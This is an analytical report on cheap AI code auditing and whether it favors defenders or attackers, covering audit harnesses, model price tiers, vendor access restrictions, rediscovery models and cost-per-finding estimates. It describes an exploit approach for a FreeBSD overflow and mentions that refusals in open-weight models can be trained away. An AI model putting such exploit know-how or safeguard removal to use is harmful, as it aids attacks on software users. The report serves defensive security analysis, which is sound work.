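# Cheap AI code auditing: does it favor defenders or attackers?

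## How does AI find vulnerabilities, and what do the price tiers buy?

AI code auditing uses AI models, mainly large language models, to search source code for security flaws. Specialists used to do this work by hand, which was slow and expensive. AI models now do much of it, and a search can cost anywhere from a few cents to tens of thousands of dollars. Defenders and attackers can buy the same search, so a lower price helps both.

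### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. FreeBSD, a free operating system for servers, had one in NFS, a service for sharing files over a network. A function written about seventeen years ago copied a credential from an incoming message into a fixed block of memory. The sender chose the credential's length, and the function did not check that it would fit in the 88 bytes left. A longer credential spilled up to 304 bytes into the neighboring memory and could overwrite the address of the instructions the processor would run next. An attacker could use this to take complete control of the machine without logging in, as Fort recounts in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

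Nobody reported the flaw until 2026, when an AI model found it. What happens after such a discovery depends on who makes it. A defender confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software, who in open source are often unpaid volunteers. Some software makers pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for such reports. The maintainers then triage the reports, deciding which are real, how serious they are and in what order to fix them. A report they confirm as a security flaw becomes an accepted vulnerability and usually gets an entry in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities (the FreeBSD flaw is CVE-2026-4747). Finally, the maintainers write and release a patch. The patch rate is the share of reported vulnerabilities that have a released fix by a given date.

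A released patch protects only those who install it. Hospitals and public utilities often cannot take their systems offline for an update. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that many systems go unpatched for weeks, months or even years. In the meantime the flaw is an N-day, meaning that its fix or description is public but many users are still exposed. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the mistake was. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and reaching users.

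An attacker who finds the flaw first keeps it secret or sells it. The attacker writes an exploit, which is working code or input that uses the flaw to do something such as take over a machine. The flaw is a zero-day as long as no fix exists, and until then even diligent users have nothing to install.

### The stages of an audit

Fort divides AI security work into five tasks: choosing where to look, detecting flaws, checking them, patching them and sometimes building an exploit. He has experience with this work and a commercial interest in it, because his company, AISLE, sells a system that does it. AISLE reports more than 180 confirmed CVEs since mid-2025. Any such system runs the model inside a harness, the software that feeds it code, runs tools and checks its findings.

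A large codebase can hold hundreds of thousands of files, most of them harmless, so the harness ranks them, typically by how easily data from strangers can reach them. Code that reads credentials from the network before login, as the FreeBSD function does, belongs near the top.

For detection, the harness sends the model a function or a file, with some context and a prompt to look for flaws. The model may return a candidate report, which describes a suspected vulnerability that no one has confirmed yet. Context can make this step much easier. When Fort tested small models on the FreeBSD function, he gave them the function already isolated and told them that the length came from the network packet. On an unfamiliar codebase, the harness has to find the relevant function and trace where its inputs come from.

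Candidate reports cost little to produce, but many are wrong, so the harness has to check them. Most of the models Fort retested on the FreeBSD function still reported a flaw at least some of the time when given the repaired version. To check for memory errors, the harness runs the program in a container, a sealed-off environment, with AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts the program as soon as it touches memory it should not. The model then writes an input to trigger the flaw, and a halt is strong evidence that the flaw is real. Fort says Anthropic's own harness works in much the same way. Other kinds of mistake are harder to confirm. A missing permission check, for example, doesn't crash the program, so a second model or a person has to judge whether the flaw is real.

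Patching means proposing a change to the code. The harness can then rerun the input that caused the crash, along with the project's own tests, to check whether the crash is gone and whether anything else broke. A maintainer still has to read the change and take responsibility for it.

Building an exploit can take far more ingenuity than finding the flaw. The attack code for FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow had room for only about 304. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the bug, solved this by delivering the code in pieces over 15 requests. When Fort gave the problem to small models, none proposed that method, though several suggested other workarounds, which he did not test. For exploit building, the harness supplies a running copy of the target so that the model can test its attempts and revise them.

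A defender can usually stop once the patch works, and needs an exploit mainly to judge how serious a flaw is. An attacker has no use for the patch. Both need to search the code, detect flaws and check the findings, and Fort argues that small, cheap models already suffice for much of the detection. He says "the moat is the system, not the model", but his company sells such a system and so has a commercial interest in that claim.

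### Paying by the token

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. By the examples in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a 100-kilobyte document comes to about 25,000 tokens, or four characters each. Input tokens, which the model reads, have one price. Output tokens, which it writes, have a higher one, usually about five times as high, and text that the model has recently read has a much lower one. OpenAI and Anthropic both add up the bill in the same way:

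cost = (new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Anthropic gives the example of an hour of coding in which Claude Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The hour costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running time.

Ten megabytes of source code is roughly 2.5 million tokens, at four characters per token. Reading it once costs about $20 at the input price of today's top models and 25 cents at that of the cheapest. During an audit, a model works in many steps and rereads the accumulated text at each one, so the price of cached input matters a lot. On Claude Fable 5.2, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. Anthropic's batch service halves the price of input and output for customers who can wait for their answers.

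The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave OpenAI's new top model his usual test, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum, with the same price per token. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, cost 25% more per token, but its drawing at maximum effort cost only 63.21 cents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results from fewer output tokens, and Willison's drawings did get cheaper at the lower settings. A model that uses more tokens can also offset a low price per token. *GLM-5.3 (max)*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model generated 170 million tokens on the firm's standard set of tests, against a median of 72 million for comparable models.

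### The tiers

A price tier is a group of models that cost about the same to use. The lowest tier includes small open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. The cheapest that Fort tried, GPT-OSS-20b, has 3.6 billion parameters active at a time. GLM-5.3-Flash, which Cloudflare offers at $0.15 per million input tokens, costs only slightly more. Closed models have dropped to the same price level. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at a price that Franzen (2026) called "jaw-dropping" in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 now matches that price. An attacker who chooses open weights in this tier saves little money but gains privacy and freedom from the seller's rules.

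The large open-weight models come mostly from China. Moonshot puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, far too large for an ordinary computer, so most users will rent it from a host. Hosts compete on price. MapleHill Labs' *GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 42 sellers of GLM-5.3 in October, one of which charged $0.05 per million input tokens for a model with a list price of $1.40. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that Kimi launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports scores on Artificial Analysis's general index, which does not measure security work: 58 for Opus, 55 for Kimi and 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

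These are the latest list prices as of early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens.

| Tier | Model | Input | Output | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or low-cost open-weight | GPT-OSS-20b | 0.11 (one rate, April) | | Anyone | Fort |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.15 | 0.50 | Anyone | Cloudflare |
| Low-cost closed | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | Any customer | Franzen |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 | Any customer | Anthropic |
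| Large open-weight | GLM-5.3 | 1.40 | 4.40 | Anyone | Artificial Analysis |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 | 10 | Anyone | Willison |
| Mid-priced closed | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | Any customer | Willison |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 | Any customer; vetting for advanced security work | Anthropic |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | Any customer; vetting for advanced security work | Anthropic |
| Top | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | Any customer, with security limits | Willison |
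| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | Any customer, with security limits | Anthropic |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 8 | 40 | Vetted users | Anthropic |

The top price tier buys some extra skill. In Anthropic's own tests, reported in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on the CVE Rediscovery benchmark. Opus 5.5, at half the price and with its safeguards off, scored 81.3%. The ability to work without human guidance may matter more than those eight points. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop new exploits for many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

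An ordinary paying customer does not get all of this. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that automatically pass many security questions to a weaker model, by default the older Opus 4.8. Security teams have to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use Mythos or the advanced security abilities of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI also restricts access. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that the company would keep the model's strongest security abilities for a small group of trusted testers. At launch, the model allowed secure code review and blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with even stricter safeguards, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With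 Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they may hinder some legitimate vulnerability research. Nobody vets the users of open-weight models, and anyone who runs one on their own machines can train away its refusals.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

According to IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024. Through most of 2025, the reported number of such finds stayed in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500 in open-source software.

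On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and set up Project Glasswing, which gave early access and usage credits to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

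After the announcement, IAPS and Fort questioned how much such a head start is worth. IAPS feared that defenders would not keep pace with attackers, because finding flaws faster does not make anyone install patches faster. Fort doubted that the restricted model was necessary at all, since publicly downloadable models could produce much of its published analysis. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, but prices soon fell. In June Anthropic offered its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and by mid-November the top rate had fallen by another fifth, a total drop of more than 60% in about seven months.

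Whether falling prices spread defense faster than offense depends first on the full cost of an accepted vulnerability, including wrong reports and checking, and on how much a cheap model misses, both in finding flaws and in exploiting them. It also depends on how long the best abilities stay expensive or restricted. The patch rate and the patch gap determine how many of the flaws that defenders find remain open to attackers with the same tools. Another factor is who can afford audit-grade compute, meaning enough model use, at sufficient quality, to search a whole codebase and check the findings. Volunteer maintainers pay the same list price as criminal groups but, unlike them, don't expect to earn the money back.

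## Why might a lower price help one side more than the other?

When searching code for flaws gets cheaper, both attackers and defenders can do more of it. An attacker profits from a flaw only until defenders find and fix it, and finding it helps defenders only if the fix reaches users. A lower price can therefore leave attackers with either more usable flaws or fewer.

Researchers treat this as a question of "offense-defense balance", a term from military studies for how hard it is to attack compared with defending. People use the term loosely, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists meanings that include spending, damage, difficulty and the incentive to attack. It also argues that a single verdict for one side isn't much use, because the aim is to move the balance toward defense wherever it now stands. The arguments below mostly concern the narrower question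 of how many unfixed flaws attackers know about.

### The case for defenders

Chauvin bases his argument in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* on the fact that attackers' stock of zero-days consists of the flaws they have found minus those that defenders have found too. When people searched by hand, each side covered a small part of the available code and the two rarely looked in the same place, so attackers kept most of what they found. Chauvin calls this "sparse sampling". Fuzzing, which feeds a program junk data until it crashes, automated some of the work, but it takes labor to set up and still reaches little of the code in many important projects. An AI model can read nearly any codebase with little preparation, and Chauvin expects this to make the search dense for the first time. Defenders would then find most of the flaws that attackers find, and if they found all of them, attackers would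 have no zero-days left.

The argument depends on flaws running out. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the codebases it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos did. His reasons are that nobody had searched most of this code before, and that severe flaws are usually easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines. He makes exceptions for a few kinds of flaw, such as race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of operations.

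Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is more confident. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage because people could find flaws that automated tools could not. An attacker could put months of expert work into one such flaw, while defenders had to cover the whole browser. Mozilla says this advantage shrinks once a machine can find whatever an expert can, and it has so far seen no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos can't. It also considers the number of flaws limited, because people designed Firefox in parts that people can understand, and so "we can finally find them all". Mozilla adds in a footnote that if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand, flaws may become more complex faster than the tools get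 better at finding them.

Firefox is an awkward example of flaws running out, though. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had already spent two weeks finding flaws in the browser, which led to 22 fixes. Mythos then found 271 flaws. If the next, better model found fewer, that would be stronger evidence.

The security expert Bruce Schneier makes the optimistic case more cautiously. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), he argues that a patch permanently stops attackers from using a flaw. Software makers could run the same search before release to remove easily found flaws from new code, and defenders could share discoveries and split the cost. He presents this as speculation that depends on five unknowns: how well AI finds flaws in closed commercial software, how secure AI-written code becomes, how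 fast reliable patches reach users, how plentiful and subtle the remaining flaws are, and whether attackers can manipulate the defenders' own AI. A few weeks later, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes this as an "OR-of-ANDs" structure, in which a break-in succeeds if any one path works, and a path works if every step on it does. Cheaper search lets attackers try more paths, but defenders can block a path by fixing any one step on it. For example, Firefox runs each website in a sealed-off process, so attackers try to combine a flaw that takes over the page with another that lets them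 escape the process. If defenders fix half the flaws in each layer, they remove three quarters of the possible pairs.

Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. Pesoli and colleagues expect the worst backlog in open source, where AI can rapidly increase the number of reports but not the number of maintainers who check them. Installing the fixes adds further delay. Chauvin points out that many household devices and industrial control systems rarely get updates, and that some can't be updated. He therefore expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough, even though he thinks defenders will benefit in the long run.

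Cheap AI also eases a labor shortage among attackers. About 4,000 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 were rated "critical", but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added only about 240 to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to use. Chauvin attributes most of that gap to attackers' lack of time. If models write the exploits, the gap closes, and small targets with weak defenses, which were never worth an expert's time, become worth attacking too.

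Schneier sounded much gloomier half a year before his optimistic essay. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) warned that AI would give average criminals the abilities of experts, and that people could no longer count on having time to patch. They also foresaw benefits for defenders, from better tools for researchers to networks that repair themselves. But the later benefits require companies to change how they build, buy and patch software, and attackers don't have to wait for those changes.

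### Are there too many flaws for fixing to matter?

Two decades ago, the dispute was about whether finding flaws helped at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered a researcher who discovers a flaw that nobody else knows. If she reports it, the fix becomes public, attackers learn of the flaw, and they break into machines whose owners patch late. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw too. That attacker can then use it in secret for a while, at a further cost C_priv, before it becomes public anyway. Reporting lowers the expected damage only if

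r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where r is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, r has to exceed one half. Rescorla suspected that it was far lower. It can't exceed the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds, and his data did not rule out that people go on finding flaws at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were practically endless.

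Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found signs that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD became scarcer over time. He and a colleague then studied more data and found that the decline started later and was slower than he had first thought.

The question came up again in 2014, when Americans argued over whether their government should hoard flaws for use as weapons or report them. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, wrote that the answer "hinges on how vulnerabilities are distributed in software". If flaws are sparse, he argued in a passage quoted by Goldsmith (2014) in *Schneier on Hoarding v. Patching Vulnerabilities*, every fix improves security, even when a foreign government already knows the flaw. If there are thousands more, one fix changes very little. The security expert Dan Geer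 proposed that the US government buy the flaws on the market and fix them all, which makes sense only if flaws are sparse. Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* objected that they might not be as rare as he thought.

Schneier uses "sparse" to describe the flaws, while Chauvin uses it to describe the search. The two uses are connected because the size of the search matters relative to the number of flaws. If there are a thousand flaws, a team that finds five a year will practically never run out, but a team that finds 700 a year could.

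### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

The measured rates of rediscovery predate the current AI models and depend heavily on the length of time considered. In 2017 the think tank RAND studied a private collection of zero-days. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) gives their average life expectancy as 6.9 years.

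Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates in software makers' records. They counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw, almost always a serious one, which happened for 12.7% of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system (77 of 352). OpenSSL, an encryption library, had 2 cases among 57. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first. The count misses later rediscoveries because hardly anyone has a reason to report a flaw again once it is public.

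Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautioned that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual. It also pointed out that RAND had measured how often zero-days became public, which is not quite what critics of government hoarding most wanted to know. But RAND's measurement is more useful for judging the effect of cheaper search, because it shows how much of a secret stock of zero-days other people uncover, while Herr and colleagues mostly compared one defender with another.

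### What happens when both sides search more?

Low overlap at one level of effort can turn into high overlap at a greater one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked this out with a simple formula. Let N be the number of flaws, A the number that attackers find and D the number that defenders find. If the two sides search independently, attackers can expect to end up with

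A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. Take ten flaws. If each side finds one, attackers expect 0.9 zero-days. At five each they expect 2.5, the maximum. At nine each they are back to 0.9, and at ten they have none. More investment helps attackers first and defenders later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. A defender with few troops leaves gaps in its line, and adding troops to both sides at first helps the attacker break through them. With enough troops, the defender has no gaps left. This pattern requires that defenders can eventually cover every point and that the points they cover hold. In software, the second condition means that attackers cannot use a flaw once defenders have found it, which is true only if the fix is in place.

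*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a more basic problem with the result, which assumes that companies invest in defense. If an attacker spends money and the defender spends none, the attacker gains no matter how much an audit costs.

### A worked example

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It takes Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea and adds fixes that never arrive. Suppose both sides keep their budgets the same while search becomes k times cheaper, so that each can search k times as much. Attackers then hold this many usable flaws:

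N × (1 − e^(−αk)) × (1 − p × (1 − e^(−δk)))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Flaws in the code at the start | 1,000 | Whether repeated audits keep finding new flaws |
| k | How many times cheaper search has become | 1 to 100 | Model prices and the full cost of an accepted vulnerability |
| α | Attackers' effort | 0.05 | Recorded attacks, and what the models open to attackers can do |
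| δ | Defenders' effort | 0.1 | Who can pay for audits, what bug bounties bring in, and rediscovery rates |
| p | Share of defenders' finds that end in an installed fix | 1, 0.9 or 0.5 | Patch rates and patch gaps |

The first bracket is the share of flaws that attackers find, which is about 5% at the old price (k = 1). It grows more slowly as k rises, because more of the search turns up flaws that attackers already know. Rescorla used the same kind of curve, which comes from software reliability research. The second bracket is the share of attackers' finds that still work after defenders search the code themselves and fix a fraction p of the flaws they find. At the old price, defenders find about 9.5% of the flaws, a share between RAND's one-year rate and Herr and colleagues' overall rate.

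Attackers' stock of usable flaws then develops as follows.

| k | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 45 | 46 |
| 3 | 103 | 107 | 121 |
| 8 | 148 | 166 | 239 |
| 30 | 39 | 112 | 408 |
| 100 | 0 | 99 | 497 |

If every find leads to an installed fix, the stock more than triples, peaks at about 148 near k = 8 and then falls below its starting level. This matches Chauvin's prediction of a rough transition followed by a good ending. If only half of the finds lead to an installed fix, the stock keeps rising toward 500, the number of flaws that never get one. With these levels of effort, the stock peaks only if p, the share of finds that lead to an installed fix, is above 0.75, and below that every price cut helps attackers.

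At the old price, p hardly matters because defenders find so few flaws to fix, and the three columns start within two flaws of each other. A patching system that fixes only a small share of the flaws found does little harm while search is expensive, but it can become the main problem once search is cheap.

When p is 1, the stock still falls after its peak even if attackers put in twice the defenders' effort instead of half. The peak is much higher, at about 385 near k = 11, but the stock drops to about 212 at k = 30.

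In practice, p may fall as search gets cheaper, as Pesoli and colleagues' bottleneck would imply. If only 100 fixes could ever reach users, however many flaws defenders found, attackers would hold about 44 flaws at k = 1, 297 at k = 8 and 699 at k = 30. In that case, cheaper discovery would benefit attackers almost exclusively, and defenders should spend their next dollar on maintainers and updates.

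Because attackers need only one flaw, the risk also depends on how many flaws there are. For a single program with ten flaws and p = 1, the chance that attackers hold at least one is 36% at k = 1, 80% at k = 8 and 33% at k = 30, so it too rises and then falls. With 1,000 flaws, the chance is close to 100% at all three prices. A well-maintained browser may therefore become safe long before a large company that runs hundreds of different programs.

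The model assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find and equally harmful, that both sides get the same price cut, and that nobody writes new code. New code would add flaws and keep the stock from reaching zero. The model also omits the help that attackers get from reading published patches.

### What if both sides use the same AI model?

The formula assumes independence, meaning that defenders are just as likely to find a flaw that attackers have missed as one that attackers have found. When Rescorla's paper came out, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied on a mailing list that this was an open question that had not been studied enough.

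AI models give a new reason to expect overlap, because two copies of one model don't differ in habits and training the way two human auditors do. Chauvin thinks that attackers and defenders who review the same codebase with the same model would probably find much the same flaws, which is good for defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise calculate that more correlation between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender. Attackers can try to avoid this overlap. Chauvin notes that they already concentrate on code that fuzzers are known not to reach. They could also use a different model or look at projects that no defender has paid to audit.

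Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a 2015 simulation with a similar result. Researchers including Katie Moussouris found that better search tools were worth much more to defenders, because the tools led them to flaws that attackers had already stockpiled. Moussouris explained that offensive experts "don't use tools; they're that good". Her explanation fits the present less well, since attackers now use AI models too, so the benefit to defenders has to come from the overlap between the flaws they find and the ones attackers already hold.

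The effect of overlap also depends on p. Suppose overlap is complete, so that defenders find every flaw that attackers find. With p = 1, attackers are left with nothing at any price. With p = 0.5, complete overlap cuts their stock from 46 to 24 at k = 1, but only from 408 to 388 at k = 30. At k = 30, defenders would find most of the flaws even without overlap, and attackers use the half that nobody has fixed.

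## What does it cost to find one real vulnerability?

We can't calculate k, the factor by which search has become cheaper, from token prices alone, because the same tokens can produce very different results. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) tested one DeepSeek model on the same ten tasks in three harnesses. Each task was to find a flaw in a real program and write an input that crashes it. The model solved all ten tasks for $8.58 in the OpenCode harness, five for $21.06 in EnIGMA, and five for $49.34 in Cybench. The cost per success therefore ranged from 86 cents in OpenCode to $9.87 in Cybench.

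Lu and Chen suspect that the two weaker harnesses waste money by cutting off the older parts of a long session, which forces the model to read and analyze the same code again. They ran each combination only once, so the exact ratio could easily change. But the elevenfold difference is much larger than the fourfold price gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A crash is also not yet a vulnerability that a maintainer has accepted.

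### The five parts of the bill

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a campaign into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

| Part | What it pays for | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| C_G, generation | Model runs that produce candidate reports, plus tools such as test machines | Runs, tokens and token prices |
| C_V, validation | Reproducing candidates, discarding false ones and duplicates | Number of candidates |
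| C_I, impact assessment | Showing whether an attacker could exploit a flaw | Number of real flaws |
| C_R, packaging the fix | A patch, tests and an explanation for the reviewer | Number of real flaws |
| C_T, triage | Prioritizing, disclosing, reviewing and shipping the fix | Number of real flaws |

The token bill for finding flaws sits in C_G. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the other four as hours of work times an hourly wage. If n is the number of candidates and s is the share that turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities, then

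cost per validated finding = (C_G + C_V) / (n × s)

cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (n × s)

Neither formula includes C_I, because a maintainer can fix a flaw without proof that it is exploitable. For a campaign that needs this proof, the cost per exploitable flaw is the cost of a validated finding plus C_I, all divided by e, the share of genuine flaws that an attacker could use.

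Validation costs n × h × w, where h is the hours spent on each candidate and w is the checker's hourly cost. Putting that into the first formula gives

cost per validated finding = C_G / (n × s) + (h × w) / s

The cost of checking candidates does not depend on the token price. If one candidate in fifty is real, someone has to pay for fifty checks per finding, even when the model is free. Switching to a cheaper model can raise the total cost if more of its candidates are false. Pesoli and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, which they consider most useful for now as part of a larger system, for example as a first filter.

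### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows that the cost of finding a flaw can be calculated in several ways, even within one campaign. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of the model through a simple harness, which assigned each copy a different file to focus on. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50.

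The $50 figure is true only in hindsight, as Carlini and colleagues say themselves, because nobody could have known in advance which run to pay for. The $20,000 total also bought the other findings, so the "$20,000 bug" some people spoke of is misleading too. Pesoli and colleagues read "several dozen" findings as 24 to 48, which puts the average cost per finding at no more than $417 to $833. Someone who wanted only the worst flaw would still have had to pay nearly the full amount.

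These averages cover only the cost of generating findings. Anthropic did not publish how many of the findings OpenBSD's maintainers accepted or how long people spent checking them. A similar search of FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested heavily for years, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found several important vulnerabilities, three of which FFmpeg had fixed by April.

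Tokens have since become cheaper, which lowers the cost of generating findings but not of checking them. If Anthropic calculated the OpenBSD bill at list price, the same tokens would cost less than $8,000 at today's top rate, or at most $333 per finding.

### 112 reports to Firefox

The published figures for Firefox include Mozilla's assessment of the reports. Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw in the browser after twenty minutes, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Three Anthropic researchers checked the flaw before filing a report, and by the time they finished, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each case, which moved much of the checking to Mozilla.

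In two weeks the campaign covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. They yielded 22 accepted vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla received about five reports for every accepted vulnerability and eight for every high-severity one.

Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 reports, including the other 90, described real bugs, which AddressSanitizer is good at confirming. But many bugs don't affect security, and people who knew the browser had to sort out which ones did. So s was about 20% in this campaign even though none of the reports were hallucinations.

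Pesoli and colleagues guess at both the cost of that sorting and the model bill, which Anthropic never published. At half an hour to two hours per report and $100 to $250 per hour, checking 112 reports would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. They assume a model bill of $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per vulnerability.

Ben Asher and colleagues say that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, and their exploit tests cost about $4,000 for two successes. That suggests roughly $200 of model use per vulnerability found, near the bottom of the assumed range. If so, human checking cost at least as much as the model use, and perhaps more than ten times as much.

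Later campaigns produced far more candidates. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 from open-source projects on its public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as valid, so few reviews were wasted. Each review still requires someone to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic says human review limits the pace. The firms had yet to review about 31,600 candidates, and at an assumed $150 each, reviewing them would cost $4.7 million.

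"Valid" is also a generous standard, because it includes flaws that were already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found 90.6% valid, but only 62.4% high or critical. For a buyer who wants only serious flaws, 62.4% is the relevant figure.

### A cheap model against an expensive one

Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. A cheap model searches a codebase for $200 and returns 400 candidates, of which 8 are real. An expensive model costs $10,000 and returns 40 candidates, of which 20 are real. Having a person check one candidate costs $150. An automatic check costs $1 per candidate, keeps every real flaw and removes 95% of the false candidates.

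| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Model bill | $200 | $10,000 |
| Model bill per real flaw | $25 | $500 |
| **People check everything** | | |
| Human checking | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost per real flaw | $7,525 | $800 |
| **Automatic check first** | | |
| Automatic check | $400 | $40 |
| Candidates left for people | about 28 | 21 |
| Human checking | $4,140 | $3,150 |
| Total cost per real flaw | about $593 | about $660 |

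The cheap model costs one-twentieth as much per flaw as the expensive one if only the model bill is counted. Once the cost of having people check its output is included, it costs more than nine times as much, and making the model free would save only $25 per flaw. Without the automatic check, the cheap model costs less overall only if a person can check a candidate for less than about $10.

With the automatic check, the cheap model again costs less per flaw, but it still finds 12 fewer flaws. If the expensive model's 20 include the cheap model's 8, the other 12 cost an extra $8,450, or about $704 each. That isn't much more than the average, and a defender who chooses the model with the lower cost per flaw leaves those 12 for someone else to find.

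*Antaeus* (2026) used 35 code repositories to test a system that finds logic flaws, which are mistakes in what a program allows rather than in how it handles memory. The system cost about $27 in model use per detected vulnerability, compared with $58 for a general-purpose agent. A simpler method that looked at one function at a time cost the least to run but detected only 9 of 35 vulnerabilities, the most accessible ones.

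A price cut matters more for the expensive model than for the cheap one. If the expensive model's bill falls by 60%, to $4,000, its cost per flaw with the automatic check drops from $660 to about $360. The cheap model's bill is already so small that no discount changes much. How many flaws cheap models actually miss has to be measured, and AISLE's tests of small models provide some of the evidence.

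The weakest assumption is the automatic check, which is close to realistic only for memory errors. Even for those, the check can miss a real flaw if the harness never triggers it. If a codebase's remaining flaws are mostly logic errors, it belongs nearer the upper half of the table.

### Newer campaigns

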